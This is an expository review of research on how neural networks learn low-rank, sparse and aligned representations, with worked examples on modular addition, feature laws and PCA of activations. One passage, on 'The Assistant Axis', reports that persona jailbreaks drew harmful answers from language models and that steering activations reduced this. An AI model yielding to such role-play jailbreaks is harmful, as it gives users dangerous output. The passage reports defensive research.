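Researchers can identify the whole structure that a network learns for modular addition, the task of adding two numbers $a$ and $b$ and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained recurrent networks on this task with $p=113$. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state. The main network had 256 hidden units and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its loss on the other pairs reached zero after about 4,000 epochs.

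The network turns each number into positions on several circles. For a frequency $k$, it represents $a$ by $\cos\omega_ka$ and $\sin\omega_ka$, where $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. It then combines the two numbers according to the rule

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_ka\,\cos\omega_kb-\sin\omega_ka\,\sin\omega_kb$$

and a similar one for the sine. A possible answer $c$ can then receive the score $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. The circles take care of the remainder, because adding 113 completes a whole number of turns.

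One frequency is enough in principle, but a wrong answer can then score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 47, an answer that is 12 too high scores 0.998. At frequency 6, the same answer scores −0.65, so adding the two scores makes it much easier to distinguish from the correct answer. Rangamani's main network used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Networks from other training runs used between six and eight.

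Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so the weight matrices that read in the numbers and produce the answer had a rank of twice the number of frequencies, or 12 in the main network. Rank here means the number of singular directions the network needs for perfect accuracy. The remaining directions still accounted for 4% to 15% of the sum of the singular values. The matrix that updates the hidden state, however, needed 32 directions.

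Removing frequencies from the output weights confirmed that the network uses them, though it has more than it needs. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% without two, but fell to 87.3% without three, 28.3% without four and chance level without all six.

The 12 dimensions come from the method the network uses to add. The variance of the inputs can't explain this low rank, because the network receives each number as a separate symbol, and all 113 symbols are equally common over the full table of pairs. The covariance of their codes has 112 equal eigenvalues, so there are no leading principal components to keep. The correlation between inputs and targets, which determines what a deep linear network learns, can't explain it either. For any fixed $a$, every answer occurs exactly once as $b$ varies, so neither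 number on its own gives any information about the answer, and the correlation over the full table is zero after centring.

A nonlinearity is what makes that method learnable. If a hidden unit computes $(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)^2$, the result contains the product $2\cos\omega a\cos\omega b$, which equals $\cos\omega(a+b)+\cos\omega(a-b)$ and so depends on the sum. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. For part of training, each unit independently increases the energy

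$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\big\|\tilde Y^\top\sigma(Xw)\big\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\tilde Y$ contains the centred targets and $\sigma$ is the squaring function. He proves that with weight vectors of fixed length and an odd $p$, every local maximum of this energy contains a single frequency. All of them have the same energy, $p/16$, so the energy doesn't favour any frequency over another.

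The theorem applies to the full table of pairs, but Tian shows that the maxima remain when the training set is a large enough subset of it. His theory also describes grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. The output layer first fits the examples using random hidden features, and the hidden units learn useful frequencies only afterwards. In his experiments with $p=71$, this second stage occurred with weight decay but not without it.

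*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the final solution. Rangamani's networks are recurrent and use a different nonlinearity, so Tian's proof doesn't cover them. The reason they settle on six to eight of 56 possible frequencies is still unknown.

### Encouraging units to specialise

In all these cases, sparsity is a property of the data or of the solution. Two 2026 studies instead added sparsity to training to see whether parts of a network would specialise.

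Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, including $a+b$, $ab$ and $a(a+b)$. They penalized the sum of $|w|^\gamma$ over the weights, varying the strength of the penalty and setting $\gamma$ to 0.5, 1 or 2, where $\gamma = 2$ is ordinary weight decay. They then measured how much each weight mattered for each rule, kept only the weights most important for one rule, and tested the remaining network.

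When $\gamma$ was 0.5 or 1 and the penalty was strong enough, a small set of weights preserved nearly full accuracy on its own rule and did worse on the others. Weight decay of the same nominal strength left larger sets that were less accurate and less specialised. One likely reason is that rotating the weights doesn't change the weight decay penalty, as in linear autoencoders. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.41, so a penalty with $\gamma=1$ is smaller for the arrangement that uses one weight.

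Specialisation was strongest in the deepest hidden layer. Its median score, which is higher when important weights serve fewer rules, was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. Earlier layers continued to serve several rules. Activation variance also became concentrated in fewer directions, as median spectral entropy fell from 3.28 to 2.28. This corresponds to a drop in effective rank from about 27 to 10 if Shi and colleagues used natural logarithms.

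Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of units compete instead. They divided a hidden layer of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 groups and, for each image, kept only the group with the strongest response. One additional loss term rewards a clear winner for each image. Another rewards equal use of the groups over a batch, because otherwise one group could win every image. Neither term uses the class labels.

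On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and some groups responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same loss terms but kept all groups active until testing. The groups still responded more strongly to certain classes, but they depended on one another and didn't work well alone. So a group's stronger response to a category doesn't show that it can classify that category by itself.

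## General laws proposed for how representations form

Each explanation so far starts from a particular loss, architecture or simplified model of the data. Some researchers have instead looked for relations that hold inside any trained layer, whatever the task. These relations connect a layer's weights to the activations that pass forward through it and the gradients that pass back.

### The neural feature ansatz

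Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed one such relation, the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). It concerns how sensitive a network's output is to its input. For a network $f$ with one output and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

$$A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ points in the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most. The AGOP is therefore a covariance matrix of gradients, without subtracting the mean, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the output is most sensitive on average. For several outputs, the matrices are added together. The ansatz is that after training, the first layer's weight matrix $W$ satisfies

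$$W^\top W\propto A^\alpha$$

for some $\alpha>0$. The same should hold for later layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own input.

Suppose a linear network turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(4x_1,x_2)$. Its AGOP has diagonal entries 16 and 1. If two layers share the work equally, each multiplies the first direction by 2, so $W^\top W$ has entries 4 and 1, the square roots of 16 and 1. With four layers, each multiplies the first direction by $\sqrt2$, and $W^\top W$ has entries 2 and 1, the fourth roots. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this pattern holds for linear networks of any depth $L\ge2$, with $\alpha=1/L$. For two layers, the proof takes one line. If the layers are balanced, meaning that $W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top$, then

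$$A=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

For very small steps, training preserves this balance, and weight decay restores it if it is missing, as in the two-layer models described earlier.

Both sides of the ansatz come from the same trained network. The AGOP, unlike the covariance of the inputs, isn't available before training, so the ansatz alone can't predict what a network will learn.

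### Neural collapse that depends on the data

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, study a procedure that uses the AGOP to build representations from data. It constructs a deep network without gradient descent by repeating four steps:

1. Rescale the current representations to length one and fit a predictor of the labels to them by kernel regression.
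2. Compute the AGOP of this predictor, here called $M$.
3. Multiply every representation by $M^{1/2}$.
4. Pass the results through a random nonlinear layer that is never trained.

A linear example shows why this leads to collapse. Suppose class A contains the inputs $(1,0,2)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, and class B contains $(0,1,3)$. The only linear predictor that gives the correct label for all three is $f(x)=(x_1,x_2)$, so the AGOP $M$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0. Multiplying by $M^{1/2}$ removes the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the predictor's output, so both class A inputs become $(1,0,0)$ and the class B input becomes $(0,1,0)$. PCA on the inputs would instead keep mostly the third coordinate, because it has 13 times the variance of either of the others.

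In general, if a linear predictor $f(x)=\beta^\top x$ fits every label $y$ exactly, then $M=\beta\beta^\top$, and the inner product of two transformed inputs is

$$x^\top\beta\beta^\top x'=y^\top y' .$$

This is 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise. Each class has collapsed to a point, and the points form a simplex once the overall mean is subtracted. The unconstrained features model produces the same geometry without using the inputs, but here the collapse depends on a predictor fitted to the inputs.

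Image datasets usually contain more examples than input dimensions, so an exact linear fit is impossible at first, but the random layers can add dimensions. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the gap between the inner products and their collapsed values then shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, up to a small error. The proof requires at least as many dimensions as examples and a predictor that is close to linear. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the representations were close to a simplex after 18 layers. Multiplication by $M^{1/2}$ accounted for all the reduction in scatter within classes, and the random layers increased the scatter.

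The evidence that ordinary networks collapse for the same reason is less direct. Beaglehole and colleagues trained several image classifiers from small starting weights and measured the scatter before and after each part of a layer. Most of the reduction came from the weight matrix rather than the nonlinearity. Attributing this to the AGOP requires assuming the ansatz, which held only approximately. The average cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was 0.74 for both a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network on MNIST. The class means became clearly more evenly spaced only in the last layer, so these networks showed deep neural collapse less completely than the procedure does.

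### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues found a counterexample with only two ReLU units. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its inputs are spread equally over the four quadrants of the plane. Its gradient is $(1,1)$ in one quadrant, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in two others, and zero in the last. Therefore

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

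The eigenvalues of $A$ are ¾ and ¼. No positive power makes them equal, so no exponent satisfies the ansatz. A wider network can compute the same function and satisfy it, for instance by adding a hidden unit whose output the next layer ignores. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on more than the learned function.

This failure would be hard to notice, because the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the square root of $A$ is 0.97. Similarity can also be high without any learning, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the value before training. In one of Tansley and colleagues' five-layer linear networks, the similarity between $W^\top W$ and $A^{1/5}$ was 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.

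Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative that has to hold wherever training comes to rest. Let $h_i$ be the input to a layer for example $i$, $\ell_i$ the loss on that example and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. At a point where the gradient of the full loss with respect to $W$ is zero, the pull of weight decay exactly cancels the gradient of the data loss. Multiplying this condition by $W^\top$ gives

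$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_{h}\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

For a single weight $w$ with input 1, target 1 and loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, a weight decay of 0.1 gives $w=0.909$, and both sides equal 0.826.

In fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this relation generally matched the final weights better than the ansatz did. But it matched poorly for most of training, and it requires weight decay. Mikhail Belkin, who helped develop the ansatz, is also an author of this alternative, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

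Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a task on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are $(1,1,0,0)$. The gradient at that input is $(0.02,0.02,0,0)$, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two inputs. But the network needs much larger weights for $x_3x_4$, because its coefficient is 50 times as large. After training, the cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was 0.994 for the new relation and below 0.068 for the AGOP. Real data are rarely this skewed, but the example shows that the inputs a network is usually sensitive to can differ from those that have the largest weights.

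### Six alignments in one layer

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader law that also covers the activations. A layer takes an input $h_a$ and computes $h_b=Wh_a$. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the negative gradients of the loss with respect to $h_a$ and $h_b$. The law concerns the averages

$$H_a=\mathbb E[h_ah_a^\top],\quad G_a=\mathbb E[g_ag_a^\top],\quad H_b=\mathbb E[h_bh_b^\top],\quad G_b=\mathbb E[g_bg_b^\top].$$

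The Canonical Representation Hypothesis is that training makes these matrices proportional to one another and to the weights:

$$H_a\propto G_a\propto W^\top W,\qquad H_b\propto G_b\propto WW^\top .$$

Each chain contains three pairwise relations, so there are six in total. If they hold, the activations vary most in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

One of the six relations resembles the neural feature ansatz but uses gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output, which avoids an inconsistency. Suppose we multiply a network's first output by 10 and change the loss to divide it by 10 again. The hidden layers train exactly as before, and the gradients of the loss with respect to them don't change, but the AGOP now gives the first output 100 times as much weight.

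The relations for $h_b$ come from asking when its second moments stop changing. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$, a training step on one example changes $W$ by $\eta(g_bh_a^\top-\gamma W)$. If the layer's input stays the same, its output changes by

$$\Delta h_b=\eta\big(\|h_a\|^2g_b-\gamma h_b\big).$$

Ziyin and colleagues assume that $\|h_a\|^2$ has nearly the same value $z$ for every example, which they call a mean-field assumption. It holds exactly for activations rescaled to a fixed length, and approximately for random vectors with many independent coordinates. They also assume that $H_b$ has stopped changing on average. Expanding the change in $h_bh_b^\top$, averaging over examples and dropping very small terms then gives

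$$0=\underbrace{z\,\mathbb E[g_bh_b^\top+h_bg_b^\top]}_{\text{learning}}-\underbrace{2\gamma H_b}_{\text{weight decay}}+\underbrace{\eta z^2G_b}_{\text{gradient noise}} .$$

If the learning term were zero, gradient noise would expand the representation exactly as fast as weight decay contracts it, and $H_b$ would be proportional to $G_b$. Usually the learning term isn't zero, so two more assumptions are needed. If $W$ has stopped changing on average, then $\mathbb E[g_bh_b^\top]=\gamma WW^\top$. If $WW^\top$ has also stopped changing on average, then $zG_b=\gamma^2WW^\top$. Substituting both into the balance gives

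$$H_b=z\Big(1+\frac{\eta\gamma}{2}\Big)WW^\top ,$$

so all three matrices are proportional. The relations for $h_a$ follow in the same way with activations and gradients exchanged.

The noise term contributes only the $\eta\gamma/2$ in this formula. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, that is five millionths, so the alignment comes almost entirely from the assumptions about $W$ and $WW^\top$. Together, these assumptions imply that every individual update is zero. An update on one example is zero only if $\gamma W=g_bh_a^\top$, and the right-hand side has rank one. The assumptions therefore can't hold exactly in a layer of higher rank that is trained on one example at a time. Ziyin and colleagues name this conflict as a primary reason that the alignments break. They expect it to be worse in early layers, where the updates have higher rank.

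### Full alignment and power laws

If all six relations hold, the nonzero eigenvalues of each matrix are equal. Since $h_b=Wh_a$, the output's second moments are $H_b=WH_aW^\top$. If $H_a\propto W^\top W$, then $H_b$ is proportional to $(WW^\top)^2$. But $H_b$ must also be proportional to $WW^\top$. So $WW^\top$ can't have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, for example, because their squares, 16 and 1, are in a different ratio. Its nonzero eigenvalues must be equal, so each matrix is a multiple of a projection onto the directions in use.

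The layer then only rotates and rescales those directions. A collapsed classifier has this structure. Ziyin and colleagues prove that full alignment and neural collapse are equivalent in the last layer of a classifier that fits its labels perfectly, provided the gradients at its output are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction.

When only one relation on each side of the layer holds, the six matrices are related by power laws. For example, suppose $H_a\propto W^\top W$ and $H_b\propto G_b$, and $W^\top W$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The second moments of the activations are in the ratio 4:1 before the layer and 16:1 after it. The gradients after the layer have the same ratio, and passing them back through the weights increases it to 64:1, so $G_a\propto H_a^3$. Other combinations give other exponents, all between −1 and 3. With an exponent of −1 between the activations and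 weights, the layer amplifies weak directions and evens out the spectrum, as the simplified Barlow Twins network does when its two views are identical.

Ziyin and colleagues call each combination of relations a phase and count at least 22. The power laws are harder to refute than the original six relations because a measured exponent of 1, 2 or 3 fits some phase, and different layers of the same network can be in different phases.

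### Tests in trained networks

Ziyin and colleagues compared two matrices by computing the correlation between their entries, after rescaling the activations and gradients to length one and subtracting their means. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, all six relations held well in the two fully connected layers at the end of the network. The correlations exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer fully connected network trained on a regression task, all six held strongly when weight decay was large.

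When the weight decay $\gamma$ was small, two relations remained much stronger than the others: outputs with weights, and input gradients with weights. The theory predicts this. In the formula for $H_b$, the factor in front of $WW^\top$ hardly depends on $\gamma$, but $G_b$ is smaller than $WW^\top$ by a factor proportional to $\gamma^2$. Training may stop long before such small gradients align. This result is better evidence for the theory than high correlations alone, because it tests a prediction about which alignments fail first.

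Ziyin and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer language model with 100 million parameters, six layers and eight attention heads per layer, trained on web text. They compared only the activations and gradients at the output of each head. These were more closely aligned than the activations of different heads, or than the activations before and after training. The eigenvalues of the activations were roughly the cube of those of the gradients in the first layer, the square in the second and directly proportional in the later layers. These exponents all occur in the theory, but an exponent of 1 between activations and gradients fits several phases, so this measurement can't determine which other relations held.

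The alignment was much weaker in the convolutional layers of a ResNet trained by self-supervised learning than in its fully connected layers. The theory doesn't cover convolutional layers. In fully connected networks, early layers were less aligned than later ones, and larger batches weakened their alignment further. Across layers and weight-decay strengths, alignment was strongest where the representation had the lowest rank. Ziyin and colleagues also found evidence against the mean-field assumption. If the length of the activations were independent of their direction, a plot of activation moments against gradient moments should show a single branch, but it showed three.

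Boix-Adsera and colleagues separately tested the relation between input gradients and weights. In their fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that relation generally matched the final weights less well than their own did. The hypothesis allows individual relations to fail, so this result doesn't refute it, but the result counts against treating all six relations as universal.

### Symmetry and weight decay

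Weight decay also contributes to low rank through the network's symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output the same. For example, if a ReLU unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves, the network computes the same function. Weight decay favours the version in which the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. As in the unconstrained features model, the penalty is then proportional to the unit's overall strength, so it can remove weak units completely and make the network sparse.

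Two linear layers also have the rotation symmetry of linear autoencoders. Weight decay then favours low rank by removing weak directions, whether or not they correspond to individual units. A ReLU breaks the rotation symmetry but keeps the rescaling symmetry.

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. If the units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so gradient descent can never separate them. Ziyin and colleagues say that an earlier paper by Ziyin, *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2024), showed that this symmetry leads units to merge and lowers the rank of the representation. Such symmetries explain why a network loses units or directions, but which ones it keeps depends on how much each reduces the loss, and therefore on the data.

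### Low rank without useful features

In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested whether low-rank structure means that a network has learned good features. If it did, a law about structure would also be a law about quality. Their measure uses neither accuracy nor labels, and compares the features entering the last layer with the network's outputs. The score is 0 if the features span only the directions needed for the outputs and have equal variance in each (a flat spectrum), and it approaches 1 as the features depart from this arrangement. Full alignment also predicts a flat spectrum.

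| Network and data | Condition | Test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| | 10% of labels shuffled | 66.1% | 0.042 |
| | All labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| | Only last layer trained | 96.8% | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | With batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 |
| | Without batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 |

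All of these networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training labels. The ResNet reached almost the same score with completely shuffled labels as with correct ones, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance with shuffled labels. The MNIST network with only its last layer trained had features that were far from minimal, but it still classified 96.8% of test images correctly. Structure and accuracy improved together in the two VGG networks, so the two are often related, but neither guarantees the other.

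In another experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into those of each test image. A fully trained network concentrated on ten features, which mostly encoded the added pixels, and generalised poorly. A network with only its last layer trained used many features of the whole image and did better. The fully trained network's low-rank solution was efficient for the training task, but its features were useless once the added pixels no longer gave the correct label.

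Nam and colleagues' score covers only the last layer and assumes balanced classes or similarly even targets. But it avoids an error that affects a common measure of neural collapse, the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. When they trained a network on MNIST with strong weight decay and almost no learning, that ratio fell from about 120,000 to nearly zero, while accuracy stayed at 10%. Their score correctly moved further from zero, from 0.59 to 1.0.

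The earlier linear autoencoder with two inputs and one hidden unit shows why the equations alone can't determine the features. With weak weight decay, it has a flat point for each of the two input directions. One is a minimum and the other is a saddle, and only the loss distinguishes them. Boix-Adsera and colleagues' relation holds at both, because it holds at every flat point. The neural feature ansatz also holds at both, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

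The relations are more informative when used in a learning procedure. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each one to update a kernel method repeatedly, much as Beaglehole and colleagues did but without stacking layers. When the label depended on the product of two, three or four of 50 inputs, both versions found the relevant inputs. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the new relation, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% without feature learning. In these procedures, the data and the kernel determine the features, and the relation specifies how each round of fitting changes them.

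Even then, the result is not always unique. When trained on half of all pairs for addition modulo 61, both versions reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Their feature matrices had the same repeating structure, in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above, but different entries. Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that almost any random matrix with this structure may be good enough for the task.

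## What principal components of activations reveal about a network

If the six relations that Ziyin and colleagues propose held exactly, PCA on a network's activations would also find the directions to which its loss is most sensitive. In practice they hold only approximately, so a direction of large variance still needs to be tested. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a chosen set of inputs and record the activations of one layer.
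2. Subtract the mean and compute the principal components.
3. Interpret each leading component by looking at the inputs with the highest and lowest projections onto it.
4. Change the activations along the component while the network runs, and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts.

The first three steps don't take into account how later layers use the activations. Suppose the last hidden layer has three uncorrelated directions, and the output is a weighted sum of the activations along them.

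| Direction | Variance of activations | Output weight | Output variance it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last step, removing each direction, shows how much the output depends on it. Direction A is the first principal component and accounts for 71% of the variance, but removing it does not change the output. Removing C, which accounts for 3% of the variance, affects the output as much as removing B.

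The choice of inputs also affects how principal components rank. If a direction separates two groups of inputs by a distance $d$, and a fraction $p$ of the inputs belongs to one group, the variance between the groups is $p(1-p)d^2$. This is $0.25d^2$ for equal groups but only $0.0475d^2$ if one group makes up 5% of the inputs. A component can therefore fall several places only because the researcher collected fewer examples of one kind. Repeating the analysis with a different mix of inputs would reveal this effect.

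### A leading component in language models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to the characters that language models can play. They instructed three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as 275 roles, such as a gamer or an oracle. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role. Lu and colleagues discarded answers that didn't play the role at all, then averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

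They then ran PCA on these vectors, so the components describe variation among role averages, not among individual activations. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were very close to the evaluators' end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the ordinary answers were 0.03 from that end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

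For the causal test, Lu and colleagues used a different direction, which they call the Assistant Axis: the average ordinary activation minus the average of the role vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. A cosine of 0.71 leaves half of the squared length outside the first component, so the experiment didn't strictly test that component. They report that the two directions worked equally well, but they recommend the difference of averages because the first component may represent something else in another model.

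Adding a vector that pointed away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life story or another identity. A vector towards that end made them more resistant to jailbreak instructions to play a character willing to give harmful answers. Without intervention, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which changes an activation $h$ only when its projection onto the axis $v$ is below a threshold $\tau$:

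$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(v^\top h-\tau,\;0).$$

If $v$ has length one and the threshold is 5, a projection of 2 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 stays the same. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with little effect on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same evaluations, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

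These results are good evidence that the models use the direction. The right control is to push activations equally far along other components and along random directions, to tell a specific effect from general disruption. A single component also leaves out a lot. In Qwen, angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon.

### Equally useful features with unequal variance

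In a language model, nobody knows the complete list of features in advance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks on features they had defined themselves. One network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each output was a linear classification of the last hidden layer, so the two features had the same role there.

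*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's activations and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clear clusters, which correspond to the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard output stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

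Suppose direction B in the table above takes the values 3 and −3, direction C takes the values 1 and −1, the first output depends only on the sign of B, and the second only on the sign of C. Keeping B alone preserves 90% of their combined variance but loses the second output. Flipping the first output takes a shift of more than 3, while flipping the second takes a shift of just over 1. In the trained network, Lampinen and colleagues could likewise flip either output for every input without changing the other, and the hard output needed a smaller shift. Experiments that intervene on the leading directions therefore need to intervene on low-variance ones too, as a control.

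Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which contributes to the gap by spreading the feature's variance over several directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

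Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, partly because variance depends on how often a feature occurs. By the formula for two groups, a feature present in 10% of inputs has a variance of $0.09d^2$, compared with $0.25d^2$ for one present in half of them, even if the network separates both equally well.

The bias varies between settings, so no fixed correction can remove it. For images of single objects, ResNets' activations varied more with shape than with colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units, ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature.

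A feature's variance may also be a better guide to how much the network uses it in ordinary tasks than in these designed ones. Lampinen and colleagues report that Fel and colleagues (2024) found that simpler features in ImageNet ResNets also tended to matter more for the networks' decisions. Variance affects later learning too. When an easy feature and a hard one both predicted a new label well, classifiers trained on the network's activations relied mostly on the easy one.

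### The order in which components develop

Deep linear networks learn strong directions before weak ones. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet to see whether a large vision network does the same. They computed the principal components of the fully trained network's activations and projected the activations from every earlier epoch onto them. The leading components were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some of the later ones didn't settle until the final epochs. Individual neurons showed no clear division into early and late. Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding what the network learns.

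The order agrees with the linear theory, but a simpler process could produce a similar order. Suppose every direction has formed after one epoch, and later training only adds a random change of variance 0.1 to each. A component with a final variance of 4 would then have a correlation of 0.99 between the first epoch and the last, while one with a final variance of 0.2 would have a correlation of only 0.71. The smaller component would seem to develop later, although both formed at the same time. A simulation in which all directions develop together and then undergo random changes of equal variance would show how much of the measured order this process explains.

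The result for neurons may follow from the result for components. If one neuron outputs $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and another $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, both gain half their variance early and half late, so neither counts as early or late. Most random directions would behave the same way. The comparison is therefore good evidence that neurons don't line up with principal components, but it doesn't test whether the network's later layers depend on neurons or on components.

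### Human similarity judgements

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran PCA on a pretrained network's representations of ImageNet photographs and split the photographs at the median of each leading component. One component gives two classes, two give four, and three give eight. They then trained new networks from scratch on these classes instead of the usual 1,000.

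The networks were compared with 4.7 million human judgements, in each of which a participant chose the odd one out of three pictures. Networks trained on eight classes matched these judgements better than a network with the same architecture trained on 1,000 classes. The leading components therefore contain broad distinctions that people also make. In CLIP, one of the pretrained networks, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones.

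Large variance alone doesn't explain the result. When Mehta and Bonner took the components from raw pixels, networks trained on the resulting classes matched brain activity worse than an untrained network did. Good classes can also come from sources other than principal components. Eight handmade classes, which combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor), also matched human judgements better than 1,000 classes did. So did groups of ten or more classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns.

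The second use was to test the leading components directly. Mehta and Bonner reduced the activations of a network trained on 64 classes and of the 1,000-class network to their first $k$ components, for $k$ from 1 to 50, and compared both with the human judgements. The 64-class network matched the judgements better from three components onwards. If training on fewer classes only removed the weaker components, the two networks should have scored about the same at small $k$. The leading components of the 1,000-class network therefore don't contain the 64-class network's more human-like arrangement.

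Class labels discard distances, which may explain how components can provide useful labels without having this arrangement themselves. Suppose four images have projections of −3, −0.1, 0.1 and 3. A split at zero puts the middle two in different classes, even though they are very close. A network trained on those classes has to separate the middle two, but the labels don't require it to keep the images at 0.1 and 3 far apart.

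### Smooth curves from random steps

Researchers have also used PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training, and found that the first two components contain most of the variance. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that a random walk, which has no structure, gives a similar plot.

Start at the origin and take three steps of length one, each at right angles to the others:

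$$(0,0,0),\quad(1,0,0),\quad(1,1,0),\quad(1,1,1).$$

Although no direction is special, the first principal component of these four points accounts for 68% of the variance, the second for 20% and the third for 12%. Along the first component, the points lie in order at −0.85, −0.35, 0.35 and 0.85. Along the second, they lie at 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 and 0.35, so a plot of the two components forms a U. This happens because each position contains all the earlier steps, which makes neighbouring positions similar.

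For a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps, the share of component $k$ is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

When a walk takes every step in a new direction, its first principal component still explains 61% of the variance, and the first two together explain 76%. The participation ratio of this spectrum is exactly 2.5. The walk's position along each component follows a cosine over time, so a plot of any two components is a smooth curve.

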